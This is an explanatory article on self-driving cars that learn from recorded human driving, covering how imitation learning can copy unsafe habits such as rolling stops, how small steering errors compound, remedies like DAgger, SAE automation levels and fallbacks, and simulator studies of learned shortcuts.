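# Self-driving cars that learn unsafe manoeuvres from human driving, and the human and automatic fallbacks meant to catch them

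## How cars learn from recorded driving and who acts when they fail

A self-driving car senses the road with cameras, and often with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and its software steers, accelerates and brakes. For about two decades, engineers wrote most of the driving decisions by hand. In recent years, the main developers have moved towards software that learns from recordings of people driving. Each recorded stretch is called a demonstration, and training a car to drive as those people did is called imitation learning. Training produces a driving policy, a function that turns what the car senses into a planned path, or directly into steering and speed.

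Human drivers roll through stop signs, follow too closely and pull out into gaps that are too short. A driving system that learns by copying them can pick up those habits, and it can also make mistakes that nobody in the recordings made. It therefore matters who or what acts when the system fails or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. Engineers call that person or mechanism the fallback. It may be a driver who has to notice the trouble or answer an alarm, or an automatic manoeuvre that ends with the car parked on the shoulder.

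### One stop sign, two designs

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the older, modular design, in which a series of separate programs drives the car. As the car approaches a stop sign at a crossroads, its sensors collect raw images and distances. A localisation module works out where the car is by matching these against a stored map, which may already contain the stop line. A perception module identifies the sign and a van approaching from the left, and estimates the van's position and speed. A prediction module forecasts where the van will be over the next few seconds. The planning module then produces a path and a speed for each point on it. A programmer can write the law into this module, so that the car stops before the line and waits until the crossing is clear. A control module turns the plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

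If this car runs the sign, engineers can read the output of each module and find the one at fault. But the number of possible road situations has no practical limit, so the rules can't cover them all, and engineers can spend years adding rules for rare situations that people handle without thinking. Nebot and Berrio Perez call this the long-tail problem.

In the end-to-end design, a single neural network takes in camera images, the car's speed and the route, and outputs steering and acceleration. Engineers don't write rules for things like stop signs. During training, software compares the network's output with what the human driver did at that moment, then adjusts the numbers throughout the network, including the layers that process the pixels, to reduce the difference.

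The simplest way to learn from recorded driving is behaviour cloning. Here *o* is what the sensors recorded at one moment, *a* is what the driver did, and π(*o*) is what the policy would do. Training looks for the policy that minimises the average of *L*(π(*o*), *a*) over all the recordings, where *L* measures how far apart the two actions are. That expression has no term for the law or for collisions. If most of the recorded drivers slowed to walking pace and rolled over the stop line, a policy that rolls will score better than one that stops.

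Hand-written rules can also make a car drive unsafely. Tesla, for example, programmed rolling stops into its planner before a 2022 recall. Someone has to decide to write such a rule, whereas a cloned policy can pick up the habit without anyone at the company choosing it.

NVIDIA showed in 2016 that a network could learn to steer from camera images alone, though only in fairly simple highway driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez attribute later progress to the scale of the data, which covers millions of hours of driving by large fleets.

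### Whose driving the car copies

The most direct demonstrations come from the person driving the recording car. The car's instruments log the steering angle, pedals and speed, while its cameras record roughly what the driver could see. Tesla gets this material from its customers. In the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), the company's head of AI, described software triggers that monitor ordinary manual driving and save a clip when something rare happens. Tesla needs this filter because the fleet produces more video than it could store. Wayve, a British developer that supplies carmakers, has no such fleet of its own. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the company pools data from dash cams, commercial fleets, manufacturers and robot operators. Dash cams generally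 record the road but not the pedals, so the driver's actions in that data have to be inferred from the video.

The second source of demonstrations is other road users. A car with good sensors that waits at a busy crossroads for a few minutes records dozens of other drivers handling the same stop sign. Software detects each vehicle and follows it from frame to frame to produce a track, which is a list of estimated positions over time. A developer can treat each track as a demonstration. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from the robotaxi company Waymo, models the road users in a scene jointly and has a section on "cross-agent skills transfer", the use of other road users' driving to improve the car's own.

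These tracks are plentiful, but they are poorer evidence of what a driver did. If the position estimate wobbles by ten centimetres between frames a tenth of a second apart, the raw track of a parked car will show a speed of 3.6 km/h. Smoothing removes much of that noise, but it also makes it harder to tell a full stop from a slow roll, the distinction that matters legally. The tracks also don't record the driver's intention. When a car hesitates short of the line, its track looks the same whether the driver is yielding to a pedestrian whom the recording car cannot see or reading a message.

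Developers train their systems on only some of the driving they record. Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence file for its application to sell its system in Europe, describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". What the network learns therefore depends heavily on what counts as high quality. A filter that removes crashes and hard braking would probably leave smooth, unhurried rolling stops in the training data.

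### The case for copying people

Elluswamy argues for learning from human drivers with cases like this one. A car on a two-way road meets a large puddle in its lane. The opposite lane is empty and the driver can see a long way ahead, so most people would steer around the water. To get that behaviour from hand-written code, a programmer has to assign one penalty to driving through the puddle and another to entering the oncoming lane, and let the software choose the path with the lower penalty. The penalty for entering the oncoming lane should normally be enormous, but here it has to fall below the penalty for the puddle. It must therefore depend on visibility, speed, the distance to the next oncoming car and the depth of the water, and someone has to guess a number for each.

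Routine braking poses the same difficulty. A driver approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard, and the amount that feels right changes with speed and situation. Elluswamy also showed a Tesla waiting for the last of a group of chickens to cross, and another backing up and driving round geese that were standing still. People could not state the weights they use in these trade-offs, but their recorded driving shows how they make them. In a post quoted in Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy called such choices "mini-trolley problems" and said that robots trained on human data learn what humans value.

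There is also an engineering argument for using a single network. When a separate perception module passes the planner a list of objects, it tends to leave out the uncertainty about each one, so a van half hidden by a hedge is listed simply as a van. A single network can preserve that uncertainty through to the driving decision.

This is a strong argument against writing everything by hand, but a weaker one for trusting the recordings, because people do not always drive in ways they would defend. A driver who rolls through a stop sign at six in the morning has also weighed a rule against convenience, and nothing in the recording distinguishes this exception from the one at the puddle. Tesla also picked the clips, so they show that a learned policy can make such judgements but not how often it gets them wrong.

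Developers know that copying human drivers limits how well a car can learn to drive. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a now common second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the policy drives in simulation and a scoring formula rewards safety margins, legality and smoothness. This can help the policy move beyond the habits of the drivers it copied. But someone has to write the formula, which brings back some of the problem that Elluswamy wanted to escape.

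### "Learned" and "programmed" cars

Popular accounts often set Tesla, with its learned driving, against Waymo, with its hand-written rules. By 2026 that contrast is mostly wrong.

Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Engineers can still prompt the network to output the objects and traffic lights it detects, which helps with debugging, but its control actions drive the car. Wayve has argued for using a single network since its founding in 2017.

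Waymo, though, was already describing its software as "ML-primary" in 2023, and said machine learning made its driving "smooth and human-like". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its current design. One learned component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A second, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A third uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. During training, corrections flow back through all three components. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end-to-end" refers to a way of training, which a system with several modules can use. Kendall concedes that any serious developer of the older kind of system uses deep learning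 somewhere in it.

Developers disagree mainly about what should check a learned policy's output before the car acts on it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks those that fail. If it works as described, the layer would block a rolling stop proposed by a policy that had learned to make them. Waymo calls the layer non-negotiable for cars without drivers, although it is itself partly learned. Kendall is sceptical of adding rules to a learned system, and says such hybrids often get "the worst of both worlds". Yet Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram, and suspects that Wayve and Tesla play down their modularity because investors like the simpler story. That seems plausible, and nearly everything public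 about these designs comes from the companies that sell them.

Waymo's training material has also changed. It once relied heavily on manual driving, but Waymo's driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. An automated critic flags poor driving in the driverless recordings, and Waymo generates better alternatives for the policy to learn from. A policy trained this way picks up human habits less directly than one trained on clips from customers' cars.

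### Who is the fallback?

The usual scale for driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of engineers. The scale has six levels, from 0 to 5. Three matter here, and they differ in who acts as the fallback.

| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who is the fallback | Products in late 2026 |
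|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road and supervises | The driver, at all times | Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised); Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro |
| 3 | The system | The driver, when the system asks | BMW Personal Pilot L3, which BMW plans to drop from the 7 Series |
| 4 | The system | The system | Waymo's robotaxis |

All three levels apply only within an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the makers designed the system. A domain might be motorways in slow traffic and fair weather, or a military base in daylight at up to 25 mph. Its limits can be imprecise. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 car drives through a short stretch of faded lane markings by following the map and the car in front, and prompts the driver to take over only if the markings stay faded.

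At Level 3, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks the driver to take over, and regulators have written detailed rules about what happens in that time. Some Level 3 cars can also pull over by themselves when the shoulder is free, but they remain at Level 3 because they cannot do so in every case. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a stable stop, which the standard calls a minimal risk condition, without help from anyone in the car. A person elsewhere may still give it advice, for instance that the object in the lane is an empty bag, while the car continues to drive itself. SAE International calls this remote assistance.

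A system's SAE level describes how its maker has divided the work between the system and the driver, and indicates little about how well the system drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can complete whole city journeys, but Tesla classes it as Level 2 because the design requires the driver to watch the road and step in. Some in the industry call such systems "L2++", which is not an SAE level. As such a driving policy improves, its fallback is needed less often.

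Product names add to the confusion. Autopilot is Tesla's name for a more basic Level 2 package that keeps the car in its lane, follows the vehicle ahead and slows for bends. More generally, an autopilot is any device that holds an aircraft or ship on course while a crew stays responsible, but in everyday speech the word suggests that nobody needs to pay attention. SAE International lists "self-driving" and "autonomous" among its deprecated terms.

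Mercedes and BMW are giving up Level 3 for now, Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reported in November. Stellantis announced a Level 3 system in 2025 and shelved it before it went on sale. An analysis quoted in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) attributes the retreat to high cost, narrow operating conditions and little use. At Level 3 the maker also takes on part of the responsibility while the system drives, which brings more testing and legal risk, whereas at Level 2 that responsibility stays with the driver.

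Tesla's robotaxis are harder to place on the SAE scale. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety driver in the passenger seat, and Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that the fleet there appeared to be running fully autonomously by August 2026. In September, according to 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘*, Tesla put the Cybercab into service in the city, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody on board can be the fallback. But the SAE standard also allows a Level 3 car to have a remote driver as its fallback, and Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla's early service had remote operators who could potentially intervene. The cars belong at Level 4 only if they can always reach a safe stop without such a person.

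Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla now promises its customers a car that needs no supervision in the second quarter of 2027. Owners would first have to add their cars to Tesla's managed fleet, which operates in six US metropolitan areas, mostly in small zones and on low-speed routes. Every car in the San Francisco Bay Area service still has a safety driver.

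## Theory: how errors and bad habits pass from the recordings to the car

A driving policy can become dangerous by copying bad driving accurately or by copying good driving with small errors. Small errors matter because each one changes the car's position and the situation it has to handle next. More recordings of the same drivers tend to reduce these errors, but they also make the policy copy any bad habits more exactly. Recordings of good drivers also contain little about how to recover from dangerous situations.

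### How a policy copies the frequency of a habit

In its simplest form, behaviour cloning trains a policy to output one action. Many policies instead output a probability for every possible action. Write π(*a* | *o*) for the probability that the policy gives to action *a* when the sensors record *o*. Training then minimises the average, over all recorded moments, of

−log π(*a* | *o*)

where *a* is what the driver did. This penalty, the logarithmic loss, is zero when the policy gave the driver's action a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, note that minimising it amounts to maximum likelihood estimation. Of all the policies that the network can represent, training looks for the one under which the recorded driving would have been most probable.

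Now take a stop sign on an empty road. A share *p* of the recorded drivers stop fully and the rest roll through. A policy that gives probability *q* to a full stop has an average loss of

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

The slope of this expression as *q* changes is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* = *p*. The policy with the best score therefore stops exactly as often as the recorded drivers did, whatever the law requires.

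Suppose that 0.5% of the recorded drivers stop fully, a figure from the regulatory history of rolling stops. If the car picks its action at random according to the policy's probabilities, it will stop fully at about one sign in 200. If it always takes the most likely action, it will be more predictable but will never stop fully, because this method works like a majority vote among the recorded drivers. The same method removes a bad habit that only a minority of drivers have. If only one driver in ten rolled through, the car would always stop fully and would drive better than the average of the people it copied.

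A developer can correct this by giving full stops more weight in the average. If each full stop counts *w* times as much as a rolling stop, full stops make up 0.005*w* / (0.005*w* + 0.995) of the total weight. To bring that share to 95%, *w* must be 19 × 199 = 3,781. If the car always takes the most likely action, full stops need only more than half the total weight, so any *w* above 199 is enough.

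Weights that large magnify every flaw in the few examples they apply to. If 5,000 of a million recorded approaches are full stops, the rest are rolling stops, and the sorting software mistakes one rolling stop in a thousand for a full one, then 995 rolling stops are mixed in with the 5,000 real full stops. About a sixth of the examples that now count 3,781-fold would show the behaviour the developer wanted to remove. Some of the drivers who did stop may have done so because traffic was crossing. The policy could then learn to stop for traffic and ignore the sign, an error known as causal confusion.

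The mathematical guarantees for behaviour cloning limit how much worse the policy performs than the people it copied, but they do not rule out bad habits learned from those people. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, say that the demonstrator can follow any policy, even a bad one. A car that rolls through stop signs exactly as its drivers did therefore fully meets the standard.

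### When the average of two good choices is a bad one

Steering angle and speed vary continuously, and the simplest way to train a policy on them is to penalise the squared difference between its output and the driver's. A policy trained this way can make a mistake that no recorded driver made.

Suppose a box lies in the middle of a wide lane. Half the drivers pass 2 metres left of its centre and half pass 2 metres right. A policy that always goes left matches half the drivers exactly and is 4 metres away from the others, so its average squared error is 8. A policy that drives straight at the box is always 2 metres off, so its average squared error is 4. Training to minimise squared error therefore favours the collision over either sensible path. Average squared error is always lowest at the mean of the recorded actions, even if no driver took that action. If 70% of the drivers had gone left,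 the best-scoring path would run 0.8 metres left of centre, and a car 1.8 metres wide would still hit the box. The effect is less dramatic at the stop sign. If 99.5% of drivers cross the line at 8 km/h and the rest stop, the best-scoring speed is 7.96 km/h.

Developers can avoid the averaging by having the policy output a distribution over actions. One method divides the range of steering angles into bins and gives each bin a probability. Another is a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) notes that diffusion policies can capture several distinct ways of doing a task, which plain cloning struggles to do. Such a policy can keep "left" and "right" apart, but it again reproduces each action as often as people did it, including their bad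 habits.

### How small copying errors grow

If a steering error leaves a car pointing half a degree off its lane at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), it drifts sideways by about 17 centimetres every second. Most people would correct that without noticing, so recordings of careful drivers contain few moments in which the car is a metre off centre and heading for the verge. A policy trained on those recordings has few examples of how to recover from that position, so its next error is likely to be larger. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) describes the same process in the steering of a small experimental car on an indoor track.

 

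Each steering mismatch can be tiny, as the same paper notes, and the car's path will still depart gradually from the expert's.

Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the car meets when it drives itself. Even a car that copied human drivers perfectly would encounter some of it. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, point out that outside disturbances and inaccurate models of the vehicle also push a system off the recorded paths. A gust of wind or a heavy load could push a car off course in this way.

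Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how badly errors can grow. Suppose a drive consists of *T* decisions, each scored from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible). In the situations the recorded driver gets into, the policy departs from the driver's choice with an average probability of ε per decision. For simplicity, assume the driver always does the same thing in the same situation.

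Until the policy makes its first mistake, the car is exactly where the driver would have been, so the error rate ε applies. Summing this risk over the *T* decisions in a drive gives a chance of at most ε*T* that the policy makes at least one mistake. After the first mistake, the car may be somewhere the recordings never covered, and ε gives no information about how it will behave there. In the worst case, every remaining decision has a cost of 1. Multiplying the chance of a mistake, at most ε*T*, by the number of decisions it can affect, at most *T*, bounds the extra cost compared with the driver at ε*T*².

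With ε = 0.001 and ten decisions a second, one minute of driving has *T* = 600 decisions. If mistakes did not affect later decisions, the car would make 0.6 mistakes a minute on average. The bound is 0.001 × 600² = 360, equivalent to 360 of the worst possible decisions, or 36 seconds of them.

That figure is an upper bound, reached only in the unusual case where all the risk falls on the first decision, so that the car goes wrong at once on 60% of drives and stays wrong for the whole minute. If the risk is an even 0.001 at every decision and the car never recovers, the expected cost is about 149. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula for a milder case, in which a second mistake undoes the first. With these numbers it gives about 126, which is still more than 200 times the 0.6 expected from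 isolated mistakes.

### When the bound is too high or too low

Cars can often recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues also consider a case in which a mistake adds no more than *u* to the total cost if the expert drives from then on, and the bound becomes *u*ε*T*. If a mistake adds at most ten bad decisions, or one second of bad driving, the bound for the minute is 6 instead of 360. But here ε must be the error rate in the situations the car itself gets into. A policy may choose wrongly once in a thousand decisions in the middle of the lane and far more often at its edge, and a test on recordings of good drivers measures only the first rate.

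Foster and colleagues found a more surprising exception, which applies when training uses logarithmic loss. The penalties for the separate decisions then add up to a score for the whole recorded drive. As the number of recorded drives grows, the chance that the policy departs from the driver anywhere on a drive shrinks, however long the drives are. This removes one of the two factors of *T*, so the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the drive rather than its square. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they put the scores on a common scale and found that the gap between the policy and its teacher did not grow with the length of the task.

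The result requires a consistent driver, a single policy for every step, and a network that could in principle drive exactly like the person it copies. People are not that consistent, and Foster and colleagues prove that when drivers' choices vary, growth with the square of the drive's length is in general unavoidable if penalties can build up at every step. A car may also be unable to copy a driver who sees more than its sensors detect, which leaves an imitation gap. As Shao (2025) explains in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, influences missing from the recordings can also cause causal confusion.

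Steering creates a further problem, because a policy can match a discrete choice such as "stop" exactly but will nearly always get an angle slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small errors can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. The proof uses two systems that respond differently to the same commands. The recordings are not enough to determine which of the two the learner is controlling, and any smooth policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of them. This bound, too, describes a worst case. The paper also shows that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

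Another way to slow the growth of errors is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and completes them before using new sensor data. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst-case growth factor of 2 to the power *H* for *H* decisions, and (*k* + 1) to the power *H*/*k* for chunks of *k* actions. Over two seconds at ten decisions a second, the factor is about a million without chunking and 3,125 with chunks of four. The drawback is that the car reacts more slowly. A chunk of four takes 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 5 metres, and if a child steps out during that time, the policy can't respond until the chunk ends.

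How much this matters in practice depends on the system. In the robot experiments of *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors had a marked effect only with the smallest data set, which had 100 demonstrations. Large driving fleets record far more than that, but their data may cover rare situations no better. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) shows that the position controller that carries out a robot policy's commands can amplify or damp the policy's errors. The version of the policy with the lowest error on held-out recordings is therefore not always the least likely to fail.

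These results are not enough to calculate crashes per million kilometres. The error rate of 0.001 is an invented example, and a realistic calculation would need a particular car's error rate in the situations it gets into and how quickly it recovers. The mathematics also shows that a policy can reproduce a bad habit at its recorded frequency, but not how common the habit is in a company's training data or how often the finished car shows it on the road.

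### Letting the learner drive and asking the expert

The drivers in the recordings rarely show how to recover from a mistake, because they rarely need to. Having them drive badly on purpose to record more recoveries is a poor remedy. According to an Understanding AI article on Tesla's and Waymo's training data, the policy would learn to swerve as well as to recover, and there are far more ways to drive badly than anyone could demonstrate.

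Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which lets the learner make mistakes so that an expert can correct them. It begins with ordinary cloning. The trained policy then drives, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reaches. A new policy learns from these answers and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. If the policy drifts towards the verge, the next round of training includes that situation and the expert's correction.

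Under certain conditions, at least one of the policies produced this way has an extra cost of at most about *u*ε*T* plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy across all the situations collected. These include awkward ones, so ε may well be higher than the error rate on good driving. The number of rounds needed grows roughly with *uT*. The proof also requires an expert who can say what to do in any situation and a strongly convex loss function, a condition that training a deep network generally doesn't meet. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, *u* is as large as *T* and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

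"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on SuperTuxKart, a racing game similar to Mario Kart. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. A person steered with a joystick while the kart moved at a fixed speed. The policy computed a steering value five times a second from a weighted sum of the colours in an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples, to the training data.

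With ordinary cloning, the number of falls per lap did not drop as the expert supplied more laps, because most of the laps were alike. An earlier method that gradually mixed in new policies still led to about two falls a lap after 20 rounds of training. With DAgger, there were almost no falls after 5 rounds and none after 15. In a second experiment, with Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of getting free.

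The experiments show the mechanism clearly, but the racing track had no traffic or pedestrians, and falling off it cost nothing. On a road, an expert cannot let the policy drift into an oncoming lorry to collect the correction. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* reviews

 several successors that try to reduce the burden on the expert. SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger ask for help or hand over control only at selected moments. DART disturbs the expert's own actions during recording, so that the expert has to recover and the data include the recovery. All of them, the 2026 paper notes, still need extra driving and an expert's supervision. Developers can also shift the car's position in existing recordings by computer, but *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) warns that this can produce states that a real vehicle could not get into.

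The nearest equivalent on public roads is a person who supervises the system and takes over when it errs. These interventions work as training data only if the developer knows why the person took over. Understanding AI gives an example in which customers switch the system off once every 10 miles for reasons unrelated to safety. If the software makes a mistake every mile, about nine in ten interventions point to a real mistake. If it improves to one mistake every 1,000 miles, about 99% of interventions are unrelated to a mistake. Waymo's professional safety drivers noted their reasons each time, which makes their interventions more useful. Nervous customers may also take over before a roadworks site, so nobody learns what the software would have done there.

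In simulation the expert can be another program, which makes the labels easy to produce. But *RoG-DAgger* (2026) notes that the expert program may consider too few paths and speeds, take over too early or too late, or rely on information that the learner cannot observe. A version designed to reduce these problems succeeded in 63% of attempts on Fail2Drive, a test with unfamiliar situations, compared with 55% for an existing end-to-end model.

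### Learning from drivers who are not all good

DAgger helps reduce the errors a car makes in copying human driving, but its labels come from people. An expert who rolls through stop signs will label the approach to a stop sign with a rolling stop, and more rounds of labelling will only reinforce the habit.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model an imperfect teacher who takes the right action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise picks from some distribution of errors. With enough data, ordinary cloning reproduces the teacher's behaviour, including the errors. If the error rate and the kinds of error are known, a learner can try to correct for them, but with recordings alone the amount of data it needs can grow in proportion to (1 − η) to the power −(*H* + 2), where *H* is the number of decisions. One minute of driving at ten decisions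 a second gives *H* = 600. In the worst case, a 1% error rate then multiplies the data needed by about 420, and a 5% error rate by about 26 trillion.

Asking the imperfect teacher about situations the learner reaches reduces the requirement to at most roughly the square of *H*. This helps explain why interactive training often works better in practice, even though Foster and colleagues had proved that it need not beat cloning with logarithmic loss when the teacher is consistent and makes no errors. The experiments by Sriraman and colleagues used arithmetic and language models, so they support the general argument but provide little evidence about cars.

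A developer of driving software rarely knows the error rate η or the kinds of error in advance, and without further assumptions cannot tell from the recordings which drivers are right. If 99.5% of drivers roll through a stop sign, it may be that good drivers roll and occasionally stop by mistake, or that good drivers stop and almost everyone errs. The data fit both explanations equally well. Sriraman and colleagues resolve this by assuming that each situation has one right action and that η(1 + ρ) is less than 1, where ρ is the largest share of the errors that any single wrong action can account for.

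This condition allows many errors if they are scattered. If the mistakes are spread evenly over 100 different actions, ρ is 0.01 and the teacher can be wrong 99% of the time, because the right action is still more common than any particular wrong one. If everyone makes the same mistake, ρ is 1 and the teacher has to be right more than half the time. Rolling stops, at 99.5%, far exceed the error rate this allows.

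Methods that weight or clean up recordings have the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues describe one, Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations, that repeatedly gives more weight to actions to which its earlier policies assigned a high probability. It relies on most of the recorded behaviour being good. Other methods score each demonstration for quality, but they usually need a separate set of already graded examples.

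Chen and colleagues filter the data and then repair it. Their software scores how unusual each recorded situation and each action is, and treats the more typical half as clean. It trains diffusion models on the clean pairs and uses them to repair a suspect action from its situation, or a suspect situation from its action. It discards pairs in which both look wrong. They tested this on simulated robots, after adding random noise to expert recordings. With noise in 20% of situations and 20% of actions, a robot arm trained by plain cloning picked up an object and moved it to its target in 44% of attempts, compared with 91% when the data was filtered and repaired first.

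The result depends on how much of the data the developer trusts. When the researchers treated 90% of it as clean, success fell to 54%, and when they trusted only 30%, it fell to 3% because too little useful data remained. The noise was also random and independent, as a faulty sensor might produce, whereas a rolling stop is a smooth, deliberate manoeuvre that thousands of people perform in much the same way. A filter of this kind would probably accept the rolling stops at the stop sign as typical and mark the full stops as suspect, and the restoration step might then turn some of the full stops into rolling ones.

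To favour the rare full stop, a developer needs a standard from outside the recordings, such as traffic law, a group of drivers chosen for their care, or a record of which manoeuvres led to harm. Records of harm are the weakest of these for common habits, because other people often compensate for them. A reader of Understanding AI's article described a turning lane with a stop sign where only about half the drivers stop. Pedestrians and cyclists there have become very wary, so the drivers who roll through keep believing this is safe, and recordings of their driving would give a car almost no evidence that it isn't.

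## Simulator and test-track experiments with copied driving

The mathematics puts a bound on how badly a copied policy can drive, but experiments are needed to find out which mistakes it makes. Researchers train policies on recorded driving and then let them drive, mostly in simulators, where crashes do no harm and every version can face the same traffic. Much of this work uses CARLA, an open-source simulator with small towns, pedestrians, traffic lights and changing weather.

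### Cars that stopped and stayed stopped

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes an imagined car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on images of both the road and the dashboard can predict the recorded braking almost perfectly from the light. When the policy drives by itself, the light comes on only after it has braked, so nothing prompts it to brake for a pedestrian. A policy trained without the dashboard would drive better. The paper demonstrates the effect in video games, where policies trained to imitate a player did worse when the player's previous action was added to the picture.

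*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem in simulated traffic. The researchers trained a policy to copy the steering and pedals of a program that drove in the CARLA simulator. The policy received one camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left". They trained one version on 10 hours of driving and another on 100, then tested both in a new town and new weather. On empty streets, the 10-hour version reached its destination in 91% of runs and the 100-hour version in only 55%. Almost all of the difference came from timeouts, which rose from 4% to 42% of runs. The researchers traced these to cars that stopped, for instance at a red light, and never set off again, which they call the inertia problem.

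A car that waits 30 seconds at a light, recorded ten times a second, produces 300 examples, and in 299 of them the driver's next action is to stay stopped. A policy can therefore match the driver in 99.7% of these examples by learning to stay stopped whenever its speed is zero, regardless of the light. More hours of the same driving add more of these examples and strengthen the shortcut.

All 100 hours came from one town with 2.9 kilometres of road. In that town and in familiar weather, success on empty streets stayed near 97% with the extra data, and the share of red lights that the car ran fell from 47% to 27%. In the new town and weather, that share rose from 64% to 78%. The result is more a warning about repetitive data than about large amounts of data. A carmaker's fleet covers far more varied roads, though most of what it records is also routine.

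To weaken the shortcut, Codevilla and colleagues made the network also predict the car's speed from the image. This pushed the layers that process the image to pick up cues such as a clear road or a green light. In unfamiliar conditions, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck. The results also depended heavily on the random numbers used in training. Of two networks that differed only in those numbers, one tended to run into the car ahead and the other kept stopping when there was no danger.

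Giving a policy a few seconds of history as well can help it tell a slowing car from a parked one, but the history also reveals what the driver was just doing. Someone who is braking now will almost certainly still be braking a fifth of a second later, so a policy can score well by continuing whatever the car was doing before. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a study from Waymo, describes how such a policy may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. The driver has always begun to slow in the recordings, but nobody has done so when the policy is driving, so the car goes through the stop sign without stopping.

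To fix this, they deleted the history from a random half of the training examples, so that the network had to learn from the scene itself when to stop. They tested the finished model in 20 simulated scenes, with and without the stop sign, and it behaved correctly every time.

Newer systems still learn shortcuts. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studied a CARLA policy that receives its route as widely spaced target points. When the next point lay in the neighbouring lane, the car steered hard towards it regardless of the traffic there. The driver's path in the training data nearly always led to the next point, so heading for it was an easy rule to learn.

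The researchers removed a late stage of the network that gave the target point too much influence, and supplied the previous and following points as well. They measured the result with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. On Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about 2 kilometres each, the score rose from 34.1 to 42.1 out of 100. The car also left its route more often, because the old policy had steered towards the target points and so brought the car back whenever it drifted off.

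### Thirty million examples were not enough

Bansal and colleagues trained ChauffeurNet on about 30 million examples of real driving, or roughly 60 days' worth. Separate software handled most of the perception, turning the sensor data into a top-down drawing of an area 80 metres square that showed the lanes, traffic lights, planned route and other road users. The network only had to draw the car's path for the next two seconds. Even so, plain cloning failed at basic tasks such as passing a parked car on a narrow street. The network's car would hit the parked one, or stop behind it and stay there.

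The recordings contained few recoveries, so the researchers created artificial ones. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve from the original start through the new point to the original end. The second half of the curve shows the car returning to its lane. They discarded curves too tight to drive and gave each artificial example a tenth of the weight of a real one, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve. The top-down drawings made this easy, because moving a box on a plan is much simpler than changing a camera image to match a new position.

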